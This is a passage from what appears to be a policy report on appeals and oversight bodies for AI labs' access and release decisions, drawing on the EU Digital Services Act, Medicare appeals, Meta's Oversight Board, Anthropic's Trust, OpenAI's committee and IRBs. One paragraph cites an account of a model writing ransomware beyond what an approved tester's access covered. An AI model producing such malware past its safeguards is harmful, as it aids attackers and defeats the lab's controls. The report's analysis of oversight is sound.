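The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge an online platform's decision about a post or an account. Article 20 requires all but the smaller platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and doesn't allow them to resolve complaints using software alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

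Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the share at 39% for the second half of 2025, when very large platforms reported deciding about 45 million complaints. The platforms supplied these figures themselves, and they lose little by restoring a post. Still, the reversal rates are some evidence that an internal appeal can be more than a formality, and a lab could set one up without waiting for a law or an outside partner.

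The independent bodies have had more difficulty. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision about three-quarters of the time.

Appeals Centre Europe often couldn't review the posts or other content in dispute. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March, counts more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in only about 2,900 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. The problem was worst for suspended users, who brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The Centre got the content it needed in fewer than 150 of these.

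Platforms don't have to obey the rulings. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions, mostly in their favour, on posts they had reported, but the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The Centre hears from frustrated users every week. Platforms have little reason to reconsider after a default ruling from a body that has seen no evidence.

YouTube told Courthouse News that it withheld material because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. A lab that appointed an outside reviewer could expect the same argument over sharing fraud checks and account logs, and would do better to settle it before the first appeal.

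The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, not whether the policies are good. This standard would suit Anthropic's list of evidence quite well, but OpenAI's factors would give a reviewer very little to apply.

The European system also lets people dispute a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported. Among the cases it reviewed, the Centre overturned 63% of these decisions, compared with 52% of removals. A trusted access programme could likewise let people challenge an approval, for instance when a company finds that an approved tester has attacked it without permission. This would offset some of the drift towards permissiveness that occurs when only refused users can appeal, but outsiders would find it hard to use because they seldom know who has access.

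Paying for independent review is also difficult. All eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that a fee structure meant to raise quality now rewards quantity. A lab could pay its reviewers a fixed annual sum, which would remove the incentive to attract cases but might leave applicants waiting. The Dublin centre already took 65 days on average in the year to March, a long time for someone trying to fix a flaw that attackers may also have found.

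### Insurance appeals

Members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, often need their insurer's approval before an operation or a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least partly.

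Success varies a good deal between types of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers standard requests to the largest insurers in 2025. They overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. (The 2024 figure comes from a wider set of insurers, so the lower Medicare Advantage rate doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became harder to win.)

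One possible explanation is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look at appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see the ones they reject. The markets differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but the arrangement would be easy for a lab to copy. Its own staff could hear appeals first and forward every refusal they uphold to an outside reviewer. Applicants wouldn't have to file a second appeal, and the reviewer would see only the cases still in dispute.

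Insurers may have reversed many of their denials because they received new documents. KFF points out that the original request might have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If the doctor supplied them on appeal, the appeal was in effect a new application, and the insurer was not necessarily wrong the first time.

A successful challenge does not prove that the refusal was mistaken. In the early 1990s, American insurers often refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer, because they considered it experimental. Patients sued, and in 1993 a California jury awarded about $89 million against one insurer. Many others began to pay. Randomised trials later found that women lived no longer with the treatment than with standard chemotherapy.

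### Why reversal rates mislead

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, insurers could have got anywhere from about 9% to about 98% of all denials wrong. The low figure counts only the reversed denials (0.115 × 0.807) and assumes that everyone who didn't appeal had received the right answer. The high figure assumes that they had all received the wrong one. The 80.7% therefore doesn't show that insurers get most denials wrong.

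People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more serious illnesses, or a doctor with staff to do the paperwork. The overturn rate also depends on the mix of disputes. Among the larger categories at Appeals Centre Europe, the share of decisions to leave up a reported post that were overturned ranged from 31% for misinformation to 80% for scams. If more people complain about scams, the overall rate will rise even if the platforms behave as before. This may partly explain why the rate rose from 59% to about three-quarters between reports that overlap by six months.

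To learn its error rate, a lab would have to take a random sample of refusals, including those of people who never appealed, and give the files to reviewers who didn't know the outcome. If the reviewers judged reliably and found 20 mistakes among 200 refusals, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 14%. The lab could publish that estimate next to its reversal rate.

### When appeals are worth the mistakes

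Reviewers make mistakes too, so an appeals process lets in some people whom the lab was right to refuse. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many mistakes of each kind are made and how serious they are. A hypothetical lab refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Its reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals that are appealed and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Refused | Appealed | Admitted on appeal (average) |
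|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving applicants | 100 | 40 | 32 |
| Undeserving applicants | 900 | 90 | 4.5 |

The reviewers hear 130 appeals and reverse 36.5 refusals, or 28%, although the lab wrongly refused only 10% of applicants. If just ten of the undeserving applicants had appealed, the reversal rate would have been 65%, even though the lab's original decisions would have been the same.

Let *g* be the benefit of admitting a deserving applicant and *b* the harm of admitting an undeserving one. The appeals do more good than harm if 32*g* is greater than 4.5*b*, that is, if *b* is less than about 7.1 times *g*. Both quantities have to include effects on outsiders, because a lab that counted only its own revenue and reputation could easily get the wrong answer.

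Counting the reviewers' time lowers the limit a little, from 7.1 to about 6.5 if each of the 130 appeals takes time worth 2% of *g*. The reviewers' accuracy matters far more. If they reversed only 1% of correct refusals, the harm from a bad admission could be up to about 36 times the gain from a good one. If they reversed 10%, the limit would be about 3.6.

Even with good reviewers, 68 deserving applicants are still refused access, because eight lose their appeals and 60 never appeal. The lab could therefore help more people by explaining its refusals and making appeals easy to find than by perfecting its reviewers, as long as this didn't lead too many undeserving applicants to appeal.

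### Cyber misuse

Most undeserving applicants to a cybersecurity programme are probably not attackers. They may be hobbyists without any authorised work, or firms that can't keep an account secure. Suppose a deserving admission is worth $20,000 and one undeserving applicant in 100 would carry out an attack. Appeals would then be worthwhile as long as a bad admission cost less than about $142,000 on average, which is equivalent to about $14 million of damage per attack.

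Many attacks do less damage than that, but a few do far more. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Only the extra damage that access makes possible should count, since an attacker may have other tools and the lab can watch the account and close it. On balance, appeals look worthwhile for a tier like Defense Access, but much less safe for permission to attack power grids. Few organisations should need that permission, so the lab can examine each of them thoroughly the first time.

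The example also assumes that each undeserving applicant appeals only once. An attacker with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a slightly better than even chance of getting in after 14 attempts, or about three months at one attempt a week. But the same arithmetic applies to new applications, so a lab that allows unlimited applications gains little protection by refusing to hear appeals. A reviewer who sees an applicant's whole history might be more likely to notice repeated attempts.

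A lax first check also changes the harms and benefits of allowing appeals. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is a security researcher's account of joining an earlier version of Anthropic's programme in April 2026. The researcher was approved within days, and the model wrote ransomware even though the approval didn't cover it. If attackers can get in that easily, refusing appeals won't keep many of them out, and the lab should put its effort into the first check and monitoring. A lax check also lets in most deserving applicants, so fewer are left to benefit from an appeal.

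### Biological misuse

With biology, the condition can fail even when misuse is very unlikely. Suppose each undeserving applicant who gains access adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. That is one expected death per bad admission, or 4.5 for the whole batch of appeals. To offset those deaths, the 32 deserving researchers would have to save at least one life for every seven of them. A team developing a vaccine might save more than that, but someone who wants quicker help with routine laboratory work probably wouldn't.

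Nobody knows the real probability. Appeals would look quite reasonable if it were ten times lower, but they would be reckless if it were ten times higher. A lab can't safely find out by experience. Its mistakes are also harder to undo than in cybersecurity, because closing an account doesn't take back instructions someone has already copied. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier.

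This is an argument for stricter appeals, in which biologists whom a lab has refused could still get a hearing. The lab could require two reviewers to agree before it admits anyone. If they judged independently, they would let in 25.6 deserving applicants instead of 32, but only about 0.2 undeserving ones instead of 4.5. The harm from a bad admission could then be nearly 114 times the benefit of a good one before the appeals did more harm than good. Real reviewers would do worse, since the same forged letter might fool both. The lab could also let them grant less than the applicant wanted, such as help with one approved project supervised by a university's biosafety committee.

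## Standing boards that rule on a company's decisions

A lab could set up a permanent board with its own members, budget and rules, rather than appoint a reviewer for each appeal. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to make final rulings on some of its decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026, two of the Board's members proposed that AI labs set up something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI already have standing bodies that oversee safety, but neither company designed its body to hear complaints from the public.

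### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, though the Board will eventually need more. The trustees who manage the money can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member voted.

Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. Under the Board's charter, a committee of Board members later takes over the search for new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms.

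A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the Board for free, as can someone who reported another person's post that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear and looks for difficult ones that could affect many other users. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published only about a dozen full rulings, so a user who appeals has almost no chance of getting a hearing.

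A panel of Oversight Board members studies each case, invites public comments, questions Meta and drafts a ruling, which a majority of the Board must approve. The panel judges Meta's decision by the company's own rules and values and by international human rights law. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. Meta has also promised to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where it can.

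Most full rulings also include recommendations about Meta's rules or how it enforces them. Meta doesn't have to follow these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. It can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which is a nonbinding review of a general policy instead of a single post.

### How much Meta adopts

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They note that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations, wholly or in part.

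The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* states that Meta had implemented, was still implementing or reported already doing 74% of 317 recommendations. The co-chairs' foreword to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) stresses that the Board requires Meta to prove implementation. But Meta can't yet prove that it has finished work still in progress, and a recommendation to do what Meta was already doing didn't change anything. The share of recommendations that led to a finished change must therefore be lower than 74%, perhaps much lower.

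In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta says it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. In the appendix, Meta lists 21 of 89 recommendations (24%) as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates, but the appendix presumably leaves out many that Meta finished in earlier years.

Both tallies also give every recommendation equal weight, so translating a rule into another language counts as much as rebuilding an enforcement system. The Board reviewed its first five years in December 2025. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported that the Board claimed gains in transparency and accountability but was not satisfied with everything.

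### The Trump suspension and the 2025 policy changes

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after a crowd of his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Two weeks later it asked the Board whether that had been right. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, which Facebook's rules didn't provide for. The Board thought the company was trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then leaving the hard question to the Board. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty based on rules the company applied to everyone.

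This was much like an American court sending a decision back to an agency. Facebook decided again within a month, setting the suspension at two years and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures who incite unrest. It let Trump return in early 2023.

The Board made much less progress on Facebook's part in the events. It asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven, including how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Board recommended a comprehensive review of whether Facebook's design had contributed to the violence, but its binding power covered Trump's account and not the software that had spread his posts. Facebook agreed to the review only in part and pointed to research with outside academics that was already under way.

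In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct and stop using software to look for less serious violations. The Oversight Board had no power to delay these changes. In April 2025 it used a batch of pending cases to criticise Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights. The Board could order Meta to remove particular posts, and did so in three cases about riots in Britain, but it couldn't restore the old policy.

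Meta later asked the Board for an advisory opinion on Community Notes, the system that replaced the American fact-checkers and lets users add context to posts. According to Turner, Meta wanted advice on what to consider when expanding the system to other countries. But Meta had not asked the Board whether to drop the fact-checkers before doing so.

### Single posts and the systems behind them

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the best-known argument that boards of this kind review the wrong decisions. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that people are wrong to picture moderation as a series of small trials about free speech. Platforms make millions of decisions a day, mostly with software, and the choices that matter are made earlier, when somebody decides what the software should detect, how likely a violation must be before a post is removed, and how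 many human reviewers each language gets. A board that hears appeals reviews a decision only after the damage is done, and only if someone complains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's software removes a million posts a month and 5% of the removals are mistakes, which makes 600,000 mistakes a year. A board that hears 40 cases and rules for the user every time corrects 40 of them. An engineer who lowers the error rate to 4% prevents 120,000 wrongful removals a year. But the engineer may have done this by raising the threshold for removal, in which case the software will also miss more harmful posts, and users appealing against removals have no reason to mention those misses.

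Douek would rather regulate the moderation system directly. For example, platforms would have to publish moderation plans and report on how they carried them out. They would also have to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations.

Defenders of the Board reply that its recommendations and policy opinions deal with systems. In one of its first cases, Meta's software had removed a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms for nudity. Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway and recommended better detection of such posts. Meta improved the software, and in about a month of 2023 the new version sent human reviewers a few thousand posts that the old one would have removed.

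The Board's opinion on cross-check, a programme under which Meta gave some users' posts extra review before removing them, is a harder test. When the Board asked about the programme during the Trump case, Facebook answered that it affected only a small number of decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported from leaked documents that it covered millions of users. Meta then asked the Board for an opinion, and in December 2022 the Board found that the programme served the company's business interests more than its stated concern for human rights. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part.

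So the reply is partly right. A board can use a case about one post to examine the system behind it, but it has to know what to ask about, and in this case it found out only through a leak. It also needs the company's agreement, because only the ruling on the post is binding.

Douek's objection has some force for trusted access programmes, where identity-checking software may turn away thousands of people for the same bad reason. It has less force for model releases. A lab makes only a handful a year, and each is already a decision about a whole system, so a board that reviewed every major release wouldn't be sampling a few cases from millions.

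### The proposal for AI labs

Kenji Yoshino, who teaches constitutional law at New York University, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian technology lawyer, agree with Dario Amodei that legislation on AI is necessary but slow. They argue that companies need independent institutions that can act sooner. They want labs to consider bodies that decide specific matters and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company has kept to its stated values.

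Such a body would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and could lose their seats only for cause. It would control its own membership. It would have a defined remit that could adapt to new problems, and a duty to act. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advice, with the difference clear in advance, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. (The authors have some interest in the idea, since the Board may hope to work for other companies. Turner describes it as "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource".)

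They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. One of their examples is Meta's community standards, which is odd because Meta loosened them in January 2025. A board at Anthropic would have had the same problem in February 2026, when the company replaced its lists of required safeguards, because the board would have had to apply the new policy from the next day. A lab could reduce this problem by promising that any change that weakens its safety framework will take effect only after the board has published an opinion on it. The lab could still make the change if the board objected, but outsiders would know about it in advance.

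Their other example, international human rights law, does lie outside a company's control. It would help with some questions of access, such as whether a lab may refuse people because of their nationality. It offers very little guidance on whether monitoring that catches 97% of simulated attacks is good enough.

Release decisions are harder for a board to judge than social media posts, partly because they come up less often. Meta's Oversight Board has worked out what its standards mean over more than 200 decisions. A board for one lab might see four or five important releases a year, each of a model quite unlike the last. A board shared by several labs would learn faster and depend less on any one of them for money, but each lab would have to trust its secrets to a board that also served its competitors.

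Most people can read a social media post and form an opinion of it, but a lab's case for releasing a model may run to hundreds of pages about tests that few outsiders know how to run. A board of lawyers, journalists and former politicians could review that case without redoing the tests, by asking what a court asks of an agency, such as whether the lab had considered a narrower release or whether its explanation fits its own results. Lawyers are good at asking such questions, but the board would still need its own technical staff to tell it when a plausible answer is wrong.

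The last difficulty is that a lab often can't undo a release, whereas Meta can restore a post in seconds. A lab can take a model offline, but attackers keep whatever they have already found with it, and the lab can't withdraw weights it has published. A useful ruling on a dangerous release would therefore have to come beforehand, which means delaying releases.

Whether a board's reviews justify the delay depends on how often they catch a serious flaw. Suppose a review takes a month, one release in 20 has a serious flaw that the lab has missed, and the board would catch half of those flaws. The board would then catch one flaw for every 40 months of delay, spread over 40 releases. If it reviewed only the releases that the lab's own staff disagreed about, and one in five of those had such a flaw, the delay per flaw caught would fall to ten months. That could be well worth it if the flaw would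 have let criminals shut down hospitals. But under this narrower rule the board would miss any flaw that nobody inside the lab had noticed, so outsiders with good evidence should be able to trigger a review too.

This suggests giving the board binding power to postpone a release for a few weeks, and treating its other decisions as advice that the lab must answer. To use a permanent veto, board members who see four or five cases a year would have to overrule a lab in its own field. To postpone a release, they only have to find that an important question hasn't been answered yet.

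### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the Trust because this legal form lets directors consider the public but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

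Its trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Recent choices include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, reported Bernanke's arrival in July.

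The Trust's main power is over the board of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing before selling shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. A company belonging to the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on those matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the terms in the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence most releases only indirectly, by choosing directors, who supervise the executives making the decisions. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, two of the directors they chose, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October.

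In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to require an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and to approve the reviewers the company chooses. Under Anthropic's July policy, the Trust can also decide on its own that the company has redacted too much of a report for readers to assess it. If the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, that finding makes outside review compulsory, even if the chief executive disagrees.

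There is no public sign that the Trust has ever asked for a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the terms on which METR examined that section, but don't mention a request from the Trust. The policy allows a requested review to be private, so the trustees could have asked for one without the public knowing.

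Complaints about the Trust are typically about its secrecy. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but say it operates in "near-total opacity". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, made the same criticism in late October. Earlier that month, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was unpublished. loops also found signs of a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might limit which directors the Trust can appoint.

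According to the same post, the Trust's directors did not hold a majority of the board in early October, though they are usually said to. The Trust fills four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not yet named a replacement. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description seems fair, since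 the trustees include a central banker and a judge. It isn't necessarily a criticism, because people with that experience may be better at choosing directors than at judging a safety case.

The hospitals in the earlier example could write to the Trust with their evidence about divided attacks, but Anthropic's policy gives them no way to file a complaint and doesn't require the trustees to reply. Only staff can use its channel for reporting breaches. The hospitals couldn't enforce the Trust's terms either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, quotes the 2023 account as stating that the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce them. The parties with a known right to enforce the Trust are therefore the ones whose financial interests it is supposed to balance against the interests of humanity.

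The trustees occasionally address the public, as in a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but otherwise the company mostly assesses itself. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said its governance leaves it wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive.

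Anthropic could make the Trust much more useful to outsiders without giving it new power over releases. It could publish an address for petitions and promise that the trustees would answer within a month, with a few staff to pick out the serious ones. If the hospitals' evidence looked strong, the trustees could request an outside review of that part of the risk report. They can already request one, but they now learn of such problems only from the company's briefings or by chance.

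### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with two state attorneys general, the committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company and kept the power to halt a release.

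This gives the committee more direct power over releases than Anthropic's Trust has, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee uses it. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The committee has good reason not to publish minutes that discuss unpatched weaknesses, but it could publish how many releases it has reviewed and how many it has delayed without revealing much.

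OpenAI has announced no procedure for outsiders to bring a matter to the committee. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been well suited to one, because the committee could have seen the internal records of how staff interpreted the disputed rule.

| Body | Can an outsider bring a matter to it? | Strongest power | Must the company reply in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Yes, after an appeal to Meta, but it hears very few cases | Order Meta to restore or remove a post | Yes, to its recommendations |
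| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No published procedure | Elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors | No |
| Safety and Security Committee | No published procedure | Halt a release | No |

Outsiders cannot bring cases to the bodies that have power over AI labs. They can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, but its binding power covers only small decisions. Companies may find it easier to open a forum to outsiders when little depends on any one case. A lab worried about receiving too many petitions about releases could let its committee choose which to hear, as the Oversight Board does, as long as it published the ones it turned down.

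### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics on March 26, 2019, and closed it on April 4. The council had eight members and planned to meet four times that year, but it never met. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn.

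Because Google had chosen the members itself, every objection to a member was also an objection to Google. An independent appointments committee might have chosen the same people and been better able to defend the choice. But a board that represents a wide range of opinion will always include people whom others find unacceptable, and the worldwide membership that Yoshino and Lemos want would make disputes over members more likely.

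Axon's ethics board was effective for a while. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on the company's police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it was developing such drones for use in schools. Axon paused the project in response to the outcry, but nine of the eleven board members still resigned.

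Axon followed its board's advice when it was willing to, but ignored the board when the chief executive felt strongly and wanted to act fast. A lab is likely to do the same when a rival is about to release a better model. The board members drew attention to the problem by resigning, which they could do only once.

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out five choices for a company that wants to avoid such failures: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has. For example, a board could be a separate organisation with a contract, and could have the power to veto or delay a deployment. A weaker power might have been enough at Axon. If the company's contract with its board had forbidden it to announce a weapon before hearing the board's advice, the members could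 at least have objected before the plan became public.

A board doesn't always need binding power to influence a company's decisions. Schuett and colleagues say DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think an ethics board has more influence if it can speak directly to the company's directors and the directors are willing to act on what they hear.

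They also warn that a board can make a company less safe. If staff expect the board to find mistakes, they may check their own work less carefully, and a part-time board with time only for a quick look won't make up the difference. A lab could lower that risk by having its staff finish and sign their own assessment before the board sees the file, so that the board's questions add to the lab's work instead of replacing it.

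## Ethics boards and monitoring committees in medical research

Axon could announce a new weapon without asking its ethics board, but federal rules forbid American universities to run an experiment on people that a review board has rejected. Large medical trials often also have a data monitoring committee, which reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial early. These committees are a closer parallel than review boards for a lab that has to keep deciding whether to leave an AI model online.

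### How an institutional review board works

An institutional review board, or IRB, reviews the ethics and safety of research on people before it begins. Congress made such boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, after a scandal over a government study of syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, states that penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943. The men who had the disease were not offered it until the press exposed the study in 1972.

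The main regulations are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies follow them for research they conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, including trials that companies pay for.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a board to have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one with no tie to the institution, even through close family. But GAO points out that the unaffiliated member doesn't have to be there when the board votes. Nonscientists may not challenge the science much. In a survey of boards at the National Institutes of Health, *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* found that nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists saw their primary duty as reviewing the consent document, which explains a study to the people who might join it.

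Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, lists the main conditions for approval:

- The researchers have minimised the risks to participants.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or an authorised representative.
- The study protects participants' privacy and keeps their data confidential.

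None of these conditions sets a numerical limit, so a board must judge which risks are reasonable, much as a lab must judge which safeguards are sufficient. The board generally reviews an approved study at least once a year, although the revised Common Rule dropped this requirement for most low-risk research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the board can withdraw its approval if the researchers break its requirements or the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants, and it must state its reasons.

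Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, a university's officials can block a study that the ethics board has approved, but they can't approve one that it hasn't. If a lab copied this rule, its chief executive could hold back any model but could not release one that the review board had refused. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer currently make the final decision whether to release a model or hold it back.

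### Who can appeal

A researcher whose study is refused has little outside recourse. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *109.6a Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020), the researcher gets written reasons and can appeal in writing, but only to the same board, whose decision is final. The University of Utah IRB also lets researchers appeal required revisions and findings that they broke the rules. Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* rules out appeals and tells researchers not to contact university executives after a denial, which protects the board from pressure but leaves nobody to correct its mistakes.

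Participants can also protect themselves by refusing to join a study or by leaving it at any time, which is much more than AI labs offer the people their models might harm. But leaving doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider whether the study should continue, and some participants are too ill to protect themselves.

Dan Markingson joined an industry-funded trial of antipsychotic drugs at the University of Minnesota in 2003. His mother repeatedly warned the staff that he was getting worse, and he killed himself in 2004. A court later found that the university and its review board were immune from her lawsuit. In 2015, Minnesota's legislative auditor found serious ethical problems in the case, and the university stopped enrolling patients in psychiatric drug trials. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* mentions Markingson's death when discussing review boards'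 failings.

People outside a study have even less recourse. A patients' group that thinks a board has approved something reckless can complain to the university or a federal agency, but it has no right to a new decision. As with trusted access programmes, only the people who want to go ahead can formally appeal.

### One study, many boards

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) tested whether British ethics committees would reach the same decision about the same study. The researchers had designed a real trial of whether to keep feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Hospitals already used both approaches. The trial would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out.

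With help from the national regulator, the researchers sent an identical application to 12 committees, whose members didn't know about the others. Nine approved it and three rejected it, all three because they considered the opt-out consent invalid. Of the 66 possible pairs of committees, 27 would have disagreed, so a second committee chosen at random would have contradicted the first about 41% of the time. (Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, and those volunteers may not have been typical.)

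All 12 committees accepted the use of electronic patient records to run the trial and, eventually, a short information sheet. But they split over a question that their guidance hadn't settled. European countries split similarly over a study of brain injuries. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that 14 countries classed it as purely observational, while France and Hungary classed it as interventional.

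People reviewing AI labs' safety decisions would probably disagree most where a safety framework is vague. To find these disagreements before they affect a real decision, a few prospective reviewers could each judge the published evidence for a past release. The lab could then clarify the wording they interpreted differently. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes a similar exercise in England, where the research regulator has several committees review the same project and compares their minutes.

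Clearer wording won't help reviewers who can't assess the science. According to *Flying Blind*, interviews with American board members have consistently found that they don't evaluate scientific merit systematically. Some ignore this duty and others feel unqualified for it. Board chairs surveyed for *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* wanted more help with the first trials of new treatments, when there is little human evidence. A reviewer of a new AI model would often have little evidence too.

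### The fictitious device

In 2008, GAO investigators invented a medical device company whose office was a mailbox and whose researcher had a medical licence they had forged. They wrote a plan to test a device for healing women after surgery and sent it to three independent review boards, which aren't part of the organisations whose research they review. The investigators chose boards with light paperwork, so the test can't show how common inadequate reviews were.

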